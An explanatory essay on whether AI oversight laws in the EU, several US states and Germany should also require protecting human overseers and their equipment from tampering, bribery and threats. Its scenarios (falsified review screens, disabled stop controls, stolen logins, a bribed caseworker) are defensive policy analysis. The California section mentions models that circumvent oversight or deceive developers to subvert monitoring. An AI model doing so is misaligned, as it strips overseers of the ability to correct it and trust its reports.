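# Should laws that require human oversight of AI also require that oversight to be secured?

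## What it means to require oversight of AI, and to secure it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the monitoring of an AI system in use by people who can disregard, correct or stop it. Legislators turn to it when software makes or shapes decisions that can hurt someone, such as who gets a loan or what a car does at a junction. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires it for high-risk AI systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and border control. The duties for these systems start to apply on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product, according to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank. German law requires that a person be able to deactivate a driverless vehicle remotely. Calls for human involvement are widespread. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns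 and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world and found calls to limit fully automated decisions and to leave room for human discretion.

These laws specify, in varying detail, what overseers must be able to do. A requirement to protect the overseers and the equipment they use from people who want the oversight to fail would be separate. For example, a bank might have a well-trained reviewer check the loans its AI system approves, but a fraudster might find it easier to bribe the reviewer than to fool the system. Whether the law should require the bank to guard against this is a security question, and most writing on human oversight has focused on other questions.

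### The people and the equipment

Published definitions of human oversight differ more in emphasis than in substance. Sterz and colleagues define it as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person, typically with authority to influence what the system does or its effects. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates how EU institutions handle personal data, focuses on real-time oversight in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), because a person can then still intervene before an output takes effect. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that oversight is deliberate, in that an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. They consider it successful only to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

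The paper's worked example is a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, and a radiologist or emergency doctor decides what to do. A senior radiologist audits those decisions, a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the tool's performance over time, and software records the diagnoses and flags possible mistakes.

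The senior radiologist and the safety officer are the oversight personnel, the people assigned to oversee the system. The oversight channel is everything they use to observe and control it. Here that means the audit screens, the flags, the network that carries them, and whatever control takes the tool out of use. Different organisations tend to be responsible for the personnel and the channel. Under the AI Act, the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, builds much of the channel, while the deployer, which uses the system in its work, chooses and employs the personnel. A duty to secure oversight would therefore have to apply to both organisations.

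A security obligation is a legal duty to protect something against deliberate interference. For example, a rule that a pharmacist must lock the medicine cupboard is a security obligation because it guards against theft and tampering, unlike a rule requiring clear labels on bottles, which guards against mistakes.

### Accidents and adversaries

In engineering, safety concerns unintended harm from causes such as a broken part, a software bug or a tired operator, while security concerns harm that somebody is trying to cause. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. If Bob repeats the calculation and gets a different number, he knows that something went wrong. The checksum works well against noise but not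 against an eavesdropper who changes the message on purpose, because she can compute a new checksum to match. To detect her changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on both the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

The textbook *Software Engineering*, in O'Reilly's *13.3 Security requirements*, traces the difference between safety and security to what a designer can assume. A designer working on safety can assume that the environment is not hostile and that nobody is trying to cause an accident, but one working on security has to assume deliberate attack.

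Only some of the safety measures that protect oversight from error also protect it from attack. The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important decisions. Suppose each reviewer independently misses one bad decision in ten. Together they miss one in a hundred. Now suppose an intruder controls what both of them see on a shared screen. Both then miss the same decision, and a third reviewer using that screen would not help. A second reviewer does help against bribery, because the briber has to pay two people, either of whom might report him. An organisation therefore cannot infer from a clean accident record that its oversight would survive an attack.

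A security failure can also cause a safety failure. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an attacker hijacks a self-driving car, which is a security failure, and the car then crashes, which is a safety failure. Human oversight is a safety mechanism, and Lin and colleagues add that attackers may target such mechanisms directly.

### Four conditions, and how an adversary removes them

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they arrive at four conditions for it to be effective. The overseer needs causal power, meaning that some action open to them would make a real difference. They need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and to know which action would avert it. They need self-control, the ability to decide on that action and carry it through. They also need fitting intentions, meaning that they want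 to do the job properly. An overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold to a degree that suits the setting. For example, a factory robot might need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications the power to overrule it may be enough. On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

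Most of their examples of failure are innocent, such as a stop button that malfunctions or a shift so dull that the mind wanders. But someone can also make any of the conditions fail deliberately. A night guard who watches a shop by camera loses epistemic access if a burglar has tampered with the picture so that it no longer matches the shop floor. A train passenger who pulls an emergency cord that a vandal has cut has no causal power. A bank clerk who knows that a robbery is under way and wants to press a working alarm button is not free to act if the robber is threatening her. An exam invigilator who has taken a bribe from a candidate's father may see the candidate's crib sheet and choose to ignore it.

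Sterz and colleagues illustrate lost self-control with sleep deprivation and seizures, not threats. Coercing the clerk still falls under their requirement that the overseer be free in their actions, though a philosopher might prefer to say that the threat changed what the clerk intended. The distinction matters little here, because the clerk does not raise the alarm in either case.

All four people may be excellent at their jobs, but Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their definition because it makes the conditions easier to meet and keep but cannot replace them. Tampering with the channel takes away the overseers' knowledge and power, while threats and bribes work on the overseers themselves, so an organisation that secured only its computers would not protect the clerk or the invigilator. Sterz and colleagues found little in Article 14, the AI Act's provision on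 human oversight, that corresponds to fitting intentions, because it regulates what people do, not why they do it.

Official advice deals mainly with honest failure. The EDPS adopts the four conditions, and its cases are largely about staff who lacked time, training or backing. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Polish public employment offices could overrule an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, but workloads were heavy and some local managers discouraged or forbade overruling it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees passed them on without proper review. The EDPS comes closer to considering an adversary when it discusses "institutionalised distrust", Johann Laux's proposal to design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be biased or self-interested.

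Eight months later, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) has items on training, workload limits, easy-to-reach override buttons, authority to halt a system without reprisal, and audits. It has no item on protecting overseers or their screens from anyone trying to corrupt them. A few of its measures, such as a log of every override or a second reviewer for high-stakes decisions, would still make a bribe harder to hide, even if the EDPS had inattention and error in mind.

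Gaube and colleagues count spotting malicious manipulation among the overseer's tasks. That makes the overseer part of the AI system's defences, which gives an attacker a reason to target the overseer first. Writing from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Secure human oversight of AI* that oversight is itself a new target for attackers, and that debate about its effectiveness has overlooked its security.

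### Three answers

People who accept all of this can still disagree about what the law should do.

The EU AI Act's existing duties arguably already require oversight to be secured, though they cover a bribed overseer less clearly. In the European Commission's current text, Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, and oversight that an outsider can switch off is hardly effective. Article 15 requires those systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use or outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, treats Article 15 as a provision on how a deployed system behaves under attempted interference. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, extends providers' security measures to the underlying computing infrastructure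 where appropriate. That could plausibly include the screens and data links used for oversight. On this reading, a new duty to secure oversight would repeat an old one. But a bribed overseer, such as an exam invigilator, is not an unauthorised third party and exploits no flaw in the software. Only the word "effectively" would cover her, and a deployer could not easily tell from that word what it must do about bribery.

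A second answer is that the law needs a separate duty that names the personnel and the channel, divides the work between provider and deployer, and gives an inspector something to check. The argument is that attacks differ from accidents, so a company that has tested its oversight against tired staff and faulty sensors has learned little about how it would withstand an attack. If the law doesn't address attacks, the company may never find out. The objection is the burden of another obligation. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, extracted 87 distinct requirements from the Act's articles on high-risk systems and found that most concern process and documentation, while only a minority directly address risks specific to AI. A security duty could easily become more paperwork. Each added check that keeps strangers from the stop control may also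 delay an honest overseer who needs to reach it.

The third answer is to rely on general cybersecurity law to secure oversight. In the EU that mainly means the NIS2 directive, which covers organisations in sectors such as energy and health, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components, and DORA, which covers finance. A compliance guide by Standard Intelligence lists all three as overlapping with Article 15. An oversight channel consists largely of ordinary screens, accounts and network links, which the specialists who protect the rest of a hospital's network can also protect, so it would be odd to write special rules for it. But these laws aim to keep services running and data intact, and an overseer's power to stop a machine doesn't fit easily with those aims. A credit-scoring system that runs all night while nobody can halt it counts as fully available by the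 usual measure. Cybersecurity law also does little for a clerk under threat. Criminal law punishes the person who threatens or bribes her, but it does not oblige her employer to make threats and bribes less likely to work.

A legislature could mix these, for instance by stating the duty in AI law and accepting compliance with cybersecurity law as proof that a company has met part of it. Much depends on what companies and regulators do about attackers when the law requires a safe and effective product but doesn't mention security.

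Medical devices are a fair place to look for evidence on that. Schnitzer and colleagues class the AI Act with the EU's product-safety-style regimes, which combine requirements on the product with duties to manage risk and document conformity, and device law works in much the same way. The two fields also overlap, because AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device can fall under the Act's high-risk rules, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains in its *Artificial intelligence* briefing. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, illustrates human oversight with a smart insulin pump, where the system proposes a dose and a doctor validates or adjusts it before the patient receives it. That doctor depends on a display and a control that another company built, as the overseer of a hiring system does, and the US Food and Drug Administration has had to work out how far making such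 equipment safe includes protecting it from attackers. However, a nurse can look at the patient as well as the monitor, while someone reviewing credit scores may have only the screen, so if anything the channel matters more for AI. A failing device also causes physical injuries that a doctor may recognise, while an unfair hiring system may leave no visible trace, so evidence of harm should be easier to find in medicine than in most uses of AI.

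## What the EU AI Act and US state laws secure, and what they leave out

The EU AI Act sets out providers' human oversight duties in Article 14 and deployers' in Article 26, and addresses attackers mainly in Article 15, on cybersecurity. Whether the Act already requires companies to secure oversight depends on the exact wording of these three articles and how far they overlap. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026 by the Digital Omnibus, an EU simplification law.

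### What overseers must be able to do

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and notice anomalies. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. They must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

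A provider can build an oversight measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures, so these measures bind the deployer. If a provider wrote in the instructions that no reviewer may handle a relative's case, every office that bought the product would have to comply. Using the instructions this way is probably the easiest way to secure oversight under the existing text. However, Article 14 doesn't tell providers to consider corruption or tampering when they draw up these measures, and a provider that wants to sell its product has a reason to keep the list short.

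Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, didn't change this, but it weakened the more general duty in Article 4 on staff knowledge of AI. Organisations must now support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

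The Act adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, such as by comparing faces on camera with a database). A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so a corrupt officer who wants to frame somebody needs a colleague to confirm the false match. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who confirmed it.

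But the check does little to stop someone from wrongly rejecting a correct match. Since both people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, a smuggler who wants to walk past the camera need only bribe one of them to reject it. This design makes sense if the aim was to protect innocent people from mistaken identity, as it probably was.

EU or national lawmakers can also drop the check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These areas are likely to attract some of the most motivated attackers. The training text *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, hosted on an EU website, gives the example of a hostile state attacking facial recognition at a border to get its operatives into the country.

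### Where attackers come in

Article 15 describes attackers as "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a vulnerability to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It also lists attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting the training data or crafting an input that makes the model err, but none that concern the person who watches the model. *Cyber Security obligations under the EU AI Act* (2024), a note from Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, describes the listed weaknesses as broadly those of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models.

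The list isn't exhaustive, though, and it follows a statement of the general duty. Article 14 treats interface tools as part of a system's design, so a review screen or stop button that comes with the product is arguably part of the system that Article 15 protects. A provider that left its review screen open to tampering would have trouble arguing that it had complied.

Article 9, on risk management, might go further. It requires providers to evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use contrary to the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. People have long bribed officials who handle money, so bribery is arguably foreseeable, and a caseworker who clears claims in return for bribes is using the system contrary to its purpose. On this argument, Article 9 already requires providers to evaluate the risk of bribery.

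Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's development or design, or by supplying technical information. These measures include some defences against bribery, such as assigning cases at random so that a fraudster can't tell which reviewer to bribe. They don't include vetting, pay or police protection, which are up to the deployer. Article 27 requires public bodies and some other deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe how they will carry out oversight. A deployer could discuss the corruption of its own reviewers in this assessment, but the article doesn't require it to.

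Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, normally within 15 days of learning about them. An incident is serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If staff discover that an intruder has disabled a stop control in time to prevent such harm, this article doesn't require anyone to report it. A bribe may go unreported even when harm follows, because the definition refers to "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" and the system may have worked perfectly. Authorities will therefore hear about few of the failed attacks on oversight, which could warn other deployers.

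### The security of the authorities themselves

The Act expressly imposes a cybersecurity duty on some of those who oversee AI, namely public officials. Article 70 requires national authorities to take appropriate measures to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity (European Commission, *Article 70*). Article 78 also requires them to have effective cybersecurity measures for the information they obtain from companies (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, lists cybersecurity as part of the infrastructure a market surveillance authority must have.

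The Act also has rules against corruption. Some national authorities license the private bodies that test AI systems before sale. Article 28 requires these authorities to avoid conflicts of interest with the testing bodies, and the official who assessed an applicant may not decide on its licence. The Act contains no such rule for the overseers in Article 14, such as a border guard or caseworker who can stop the system.

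The legislators may simply not have considered giving overseers this protection, so the difference does not show that they left it out deliberately. The overseers' situation is different from the other two. The authorities hold trade secrets and perhaps source code, which companies would not hand over without some assurance, and the rule about licences protects decisions worth a lot of money to the applicant. The comparison is better evidence that a duty of this kind is easy to write. The one in Article 70 takes a single sentence, although the word "adequate" leaves almost all of what it requires undefined.

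### Five attacks on a welfare office

Imagine a city welfare office buys an AI system to look for fraud in benefit claims. When the system flags a claim, it puts the payment on hold. Two caseworkers, Anna and Jonas, then review the flag separately. If both confirm it, the office opens a fraud case, and if either rejects it, the office pays. Either caseworker can also pause the system.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so the software company is a provider of a high-risk system and the office is a deployer. Employing Anna and Jonas as reviewers doesn't by itself change that classification. Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer can't in fact overturn its output. The office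 chose to have two reviewers, since the two-person check in Article 14 doesn't apply to a system that doesn't identify people by face or fingerprint.

If an intruder changes the review screen so that honest claimants seem to have undeclared income, Anna and Jonas both see the same false figures and confirm the flags. The Act addresses this case fairly well. Article 14 requires the provider to enable them to interpret the output correctly, and Article 15 requires the provider to make the system resilient against outsiders who alter that output.

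But the office may read the flags in its own case-management software, which another company supplied years ago. If the intruder changes the figures there, the AI system still sent the correct output, and its provider can plausibly deny responsibility. The office must follow the AI provider's instructions, but if these don't mention the other software, nothing in the Act clearly requires the office to protect it.

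After an update, the system starts holding the payments of everyone who has moved house in the past year. Jonas presses pause, but nothing happens because an intruder has disabled the control. Article 14 requires the provider to supply a way to halt the system in a safe state. Here, a safe state would have to include releasing the payments, since families would otherwise still be without money after the system stopped.

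Article 15 fits this case less well. The intruder hasn't changed any flags, so the provider could argue that the system's outputs and performance are the same as before, and a court would have to decide whether he had altered its "use". The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as an option, in a paragraph about errors and faults. Article 26 requires the office to suspend the system once it has reason to think that using it may present a risk. To do that, the office needs a method that doesn't depend on the blocked button, such as an arrangement with its bank to pay the held claims. The Act does not require the office to set up such a method in advance or to practise using it.

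Someone steals Anna's password and rejects forty flags in her name. He is clearly unauthorised, but whether he has exploited a vulnerability of the system depends on how he got in. If the provider lets reviewers log in with only a password, the weak login is arguably a flaw in the product, for which the provider is responsible. But if Anna reused her password on a shopping website that later leaked it, the provider will say its product worked as designed.

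*Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* lists a disgruntled former employee who still has his login as a typical attacker. Only the office can close that account, and Article 26 has no specific rule about accounts. The Act is more useful after an attack, because the system must record events automatically and the office must keep the records it controls for at least six months. But the rule that logs must identify the reviewers applies only to remote biometric identification. A provider could argue that a welfare system need only record that someone rejected a flag, not who did.

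A claimant who has invented two children bribes Jonas, one of the two reviewers, to reject the flag on his claim. The office pays unless both reviewers confirm the flag, so the claim is paid even though Anna honestly confirms it. Sending disagreements to a supervisor would fix this, but the Act doesn't require it. Article 15 does not apply, because Jonas is authorised to reject flags. The office also seems to have complied with Article 26, because Jonas is competent, trained, supported by his managers and authorised to overrule the system.

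That leaves the word "effectively" in Article 14 and the argument about foreseeable misuse in Article 9. Both bind the provider, not the office that hired Jonas. The Act doesn't expressly require that office to assign cases at random, recheck a sample of rejected flags or ask staff about conflicts of interest. The office probably has anti-corruption rules that apply to all its staff, and bribery is a crime. But somebody has to notice the bribery before either can be enforced, and a corrupt override looks just like the independent human judgement that Article 14 is meant to allow.

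Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, describes this problem more generally. Article 14 requires a capability, but a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether the office assigned and trained someone. As evidence that the two can differ, Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Those clinicians were presumably doing their best. A bribed reviewer has a reason to keep the paperwork in order, so procedure is even weaker evidence of how well he oversees the system.

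**A threatened reviewer.** A man waits by Anna's car and tells her to reject the flag on his brother's claim. Here too, one reviewer's decision is enough. The closest provision is Article 26, which requires the office to give overseers the "necessary support". A court could read "support" to include a way to hand over the case and report the threat in confidence. But the word appears alongside competence, training and authority, so it more naturally means time, tools and backing from managers.

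EU health and safety law requires the office to protect Anna from violence at work. But that law is meant to keep her from harm, and she can avoid harm by doing what the man wants. The provider could hide reviewers' names from claimants or add a discreet way to signal that a decision was made under duress. Neither Article 14 nor Article 15 mentions such measures.

### Whether other EU laws fill the gap

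The Cyber Resilience Act, the NIS2 directive and Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, apply alongside the AI Act. Article 32 binds anyone who processes personal data. These laws would cover the welfare office's problems roughly as follows.

| Attack | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS2 | GDPR, Article 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified display | Yes, within the product | Yes, if it covers the office | Yes |
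| Blocked stop control | Probably | Partly | Doubtful |
| Stolen login | Partly | Yes, if it covers the office | Yes |
| Bribed reviewer | No | Partly | Partly |
| Threatened reviewer | No | Hardly | Hardly |

Of the three, the Cyber Resilience Act best protects the stop control. Its main duties, which apply from 11 December 2027, include protecting the integrity of data and commands against changes the user hasn't authorised. An instruction to stop is a command, so a manufacturer could not easily claim that the duty doesn't cover it. The Act also requires protection against unauthorised access, which would help with the stolen login.

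The Digital Omnibus adds a rule to the AI Act that was already in the Cyber Resilience Act. If a high-risk system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its conditions, authorities must treat it as complying with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The EU presents this change in the recitals as a way to make the existing rule more visible. The EU has therefore partly adopted the approach of relying on general cybersecurity law, but only for Article 15. A provider that uses the rule must still show under Article 14 that people can oversee the system effectively.

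The Cyber Resilience Act also does not regulate how the office manages its accounts or staff, because it binds the manufacturer. It generally does not cover software that customers use purely as an online service, so it may not help Anna and Jonas at all if they work in a web browser.

NIS2 does bind the organisation that uses the technology. It is a directive, so it works through national laws, and it covers local government only where the member state chooses to include it. It may therefore not cover a city welfare office. Where it applies, it requires measures on access control and "human resources security", which could include background checks for people in sensitive posts. This is the closest cybersecurity law comes to addressing the bribed reviewer. But these measures are meant to protect networks and information systems, and Jonas has not damaged either.

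Article 32 of the GDPR is probably the most useful provision for the welfare office. It applies regardless of the office's size because benefit claims contain personal data. It requires the office and its contractors to secure their data processing in proportion to the risk and to test their security measures regularly. This covers falsified records and stolen logins, whether an outsider or an employee is responsible. The office must also take steps to ensure that its staff process personal data only on its instructions. If those instructions are to judge each flag on its merits, Jonas has violated them, and a data protection authority could reasonably ask what the office did to prevent this.

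But the GDPR protects people by protecting their data, so it protects oversight only indirectly. The overseer of an AI system that balances a power grid may handle hardly any personal data. Even in the welfare office, an intruder can disable the pause button without touching any records. It would also be hard to read Article 32 as a duty to help Anna when someone threatens her in a car park.

Existing law covers the technical attacks reasonably well, at least for a deployer that falls under all three laws. It partly covers bribery and barely covers threats. A deployer would also have to piece together its duties from four laws with different scopes and regulators, and it could comply with each without considering the security of its oversight as a whole.

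### Standards and the postponement

Most companies will comply with the AI Act by following harmonised standards, detailed technical documents that the EU recognises for this purpose. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Much of the meaning of "effectively" will therefore depend on the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. They planned one standard for human oversight, logging and transparency, and another for cybersecurity. The security of oversight belongs to both subjects, so each group of drafters could easily leave it to the other.

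*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) described the European standards work and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, as still in development. In July 2026 the EU's legislators used the Digital Omnibus to postpone the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as the welfare office's, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Their reasons included delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

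The welfare office may have much longer than that before the duties apply. A system already on the market before the new date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the legislators explained that the exemption also covers later copies of the same model. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A city that buys an established fraud detector in 2028 could therefore use it for about two years before Articles 14, 15 and 26 apply.

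When the standards arrive, somebody will have to test compliance with them, and Langer and colleagues compare two ways to do so. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that a stop button exists and that the overseer has had training. Alternatively, researchers can run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system, and measure how often they notice and correct bad outputs. Checklists are cheap, but an auditor using one may approve oversight that doesn't work. Experiments give better evidence, but they require specialists in human behaviour, and findings about a hiring tool may not apply to a vehicle.

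Both methods, as Langer and colleagues present them, are about whether overseers catch a system's mistakes. A stop button that any intruder could disable would pass the sample checklist. Researchers could easily extend the experiments, for instance by tampering with the screen in some trials and seeing whether anyone notices. Bribery is harder to test, since an honest volunteer who pretends to take money tells you little about how a real employee with debts would act. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

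The delay gives the EU time to deal with this without new legislation. The Commission has to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15 and, since the Digital Omnibus, Article 26. It could use them to explain that oversight isn't effective if an outsider can disable it, and that support for overseers includes help against threats. The guidelines would not bind courts, but companies and inspectors would probably follow them.

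The Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14, 15 and 26. Its purpose was to simplify the Act, so this is weak evidence that legislators considered and rejected a duty to secure oversight. Bauer argues that, for now, only contracts can settle whether the human behind an AI system is a real safeguard. A city with a good procurement department could already require its supplier to provide separate logins, tamper-evident records and a second way to stop the system.

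### California, New York and Illinois

The US state laws most often compared with the AI Act apply to different organisations, namely the companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. A welfare office that only uses such a model has no duties under them. The developers have overseers too. Internal reviewers study test results and advise on whether a model is safe to release, and outside auditors may check their work.

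California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company secures the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) against modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Because it covers insiders, this provision is broader than the EU's concern with "unauthorised third parties". But it deals only with securing the model and doesn't mention the reviewers or the test results they rely on.

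SB 53 addresses interference with oversight when the model causes it. The framework it requires must cover the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to subvert their monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. If a person bribed an employee to switch off the same monitoring, the company would have to report it only if it met another of the law's definitions of a reportable incident, most of which require actual harm.

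The law protects internal reviewers mainly from their own employer. A developer may not retaliate against staff who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to report. A manager who wants a model released on time may be the person most likely to pressure a reviewer. EU law gives similar protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act. Such protection helps less when an outsider is blackmailing a reviewer, because the report she is afraid to make may be about herself.

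New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California generally allows. New York will learn of incidents sooner than California, but the shorter deadline does not make reviewers harder to corrupt.

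Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Independence guards against an auditor who wants to please a client, but it doesn't stop an intruder from altering the evidence the auditor receives. An auditor who works for several developers will also hold information about the weak points of all their models, which makes the audit files worth stealing. Still, an annual audit is a natural time to ask how a company protects its own reviewers from bribes and tampering.

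## Driverless vehicles in Germany and the United States

German law already joins two duties that the EU AI Act leaves in separate articles. It requires a person who can stop a driverless vehicle remotely and protection for the radio link that person uses. Both duties are in the Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), to which the legislature added rules for driverless vehicles in 2021. These rules cover vehicles that drive themselves within an officially approved area, such as a shuttle bus on a set network of streets.

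### The supervisor and the radio link

Each of these vehicles needs a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it remotely and authorise its manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch it all the time. Suppose a shuttle comes up behind a broken-down lorry and can pass it only by crossing a solid white line. The shuttle may not decide by itself to break a traffic rule, so it enters the minimal-risk state, stopping in the safest place it can reach with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a way past the lorry and sends the supervisor data about the situation. If she considers the manoeuvre safe, she authorises it, and the shuttle carries it out.

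The supervisor depends heavily on this exchange because she is probably miles away and gets most of her information about the street from the shuttle. Section 1e requires the shuttle's equipment to keep its radio links, particularly the link to the supervisor, stable and protected against unauthorised interference. If the link breaks or someone accesses it without permission, the shuttle must put itself into the minimal-risk state.

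Article 14 of the AI Act also requires a way to halt a system safely, but it doesn't specify what the system must do when its overseers can no longer reach it. The German rule specifies in advance what happens if the protection fails. A shuttle that has lost contact with its supervisor must not simply carry on. But equipment can react only to an intrusion it detects, and it may be unable to distinguish the supervisor from a thief who logs in with her password.

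Section 1f makes the manufacturer responsible for most of the technical security. Throughout the vehicle's development and operating life, the manufacturer must prove to the authorities that the vehicle's electronics, and any electronics connected to the vehicle, are secure against attack. The connected electronics plausibly include the supervisor's workstation. In the welfare office described earlier, no one would clearly be responsible if an intruder falsified the flags in another company's software. A German vehicle manufacturer would find it harder to disclaim responsibility for a connected system.

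The manufacturer must also report tampering to the authorities as soon as it notices any, and take the necessary measures. Unlike the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, this one applies even if no one was harmed. The manufacturer would still have to report an intruder who reached the radio link and then gave up. But the duty covers tampering with the vehicle and its electronics, so a manufacturer that learned a supervisor had been bribed would not clearly have to report the bribery.

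A record of the supervisor's orders would help to investigate either case. The vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, must store the commands it receives from outside and the times when supervisors released manoeuvres. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), or AFGBV, a regulation made under the Act, requires the stored data to include the source, destination and time of each transmission. The authorities can also demand the supervisor's name. An inspector could therefore compare the commands with the staff rota and ask why a supervisor released a particular manoeuvre.

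### Who can stop the vehicle and who can move it

The Road Traffic Act treats an order to stop differently from an order to move. Under section 1e(2) no. 8, the supervisor or a passenger can deactivate the vehicle at any time, and it must then enter the minimal-risk state. The vehicle doesn't assess whether they had a good reason. Under no. 5, the vehicle must check any manoeuvre that the supervisor sets. If the manoeuvre would endanger road users or bystanders, the vehicle must refuse it and enter the minimal-risk state.

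Suppose a blackmailer forces a supervisor to send a shuttle through a crowded street market. If the check works, the shuttle detects the people and stops instead of following the instruction. The blackmailer could also force her to stop the shuttle. In both cases, the worst outcome is that the shuttle stands still with its hazard lights on.

This protection works the same way whether the supervisor took a bribe, somebody stole her login, an intruder falsified her screen or she made a mistake. That is a considerable advantage over trying to detect corruption. Of the four conditions for effective oversight, the rule acts on causal power. It reduces the supervisor's power to do harm and leaves intact her power to prevent it, but it can't give a corrupt supervisor fitting intentions.

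An unusual manoeuvre goes ahead only if the supervisor approves it and the vehicle finds no danger to people. Either of them can stop the vehicle alone, and so can a passenger. An attacker therefore has to compromise both the supervisor and the vehicle to cause a collision, but only one of them to cause a stop.

The law does little to prevent false stops. Even if the vehicle recognises a stop order as a forgery, no. 10 requires it to stop, because the forger has accessed its radio link without permission. For one shuttle on a side street, this is a nuisance. It would be more serious if an intruder took over a control room and stopped a whole fleet at once, since the vehicles might block junctions and delay ambulances. The Act requires each vehicle to stop in the safest place it can reach, but it doesn't limit how many vehicles one person can stop.

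Accepting false stops lets the law give more people the power to stop a vehicle. A passenger can deactivate a shuttle without a login if its supervisor has fallen asleep or taken a bribe. The AFGBV also expects manufacturers to consider technical measures that let emergency crews shut down the self-driving functions after an accident. The checks apply to orders to move, so they shouldn't delay an honest supervisor who needs to stop the vehicle. The supervisor matters more for an empty delivery van, which has no passenger to stop it.

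The check on manoeuvres is also weak because it covers only danger to people. The supervisor's job includes releasing manoeuvres that break traffic rules, such as crossing the solid line, so the vehicle can't reject a manoeuvre merely because it is illegal. If thieves bribed a supervisor to direct a delivery van into a quiet yard, the van might detect no danger to anyone and carry out the manoeuvre.

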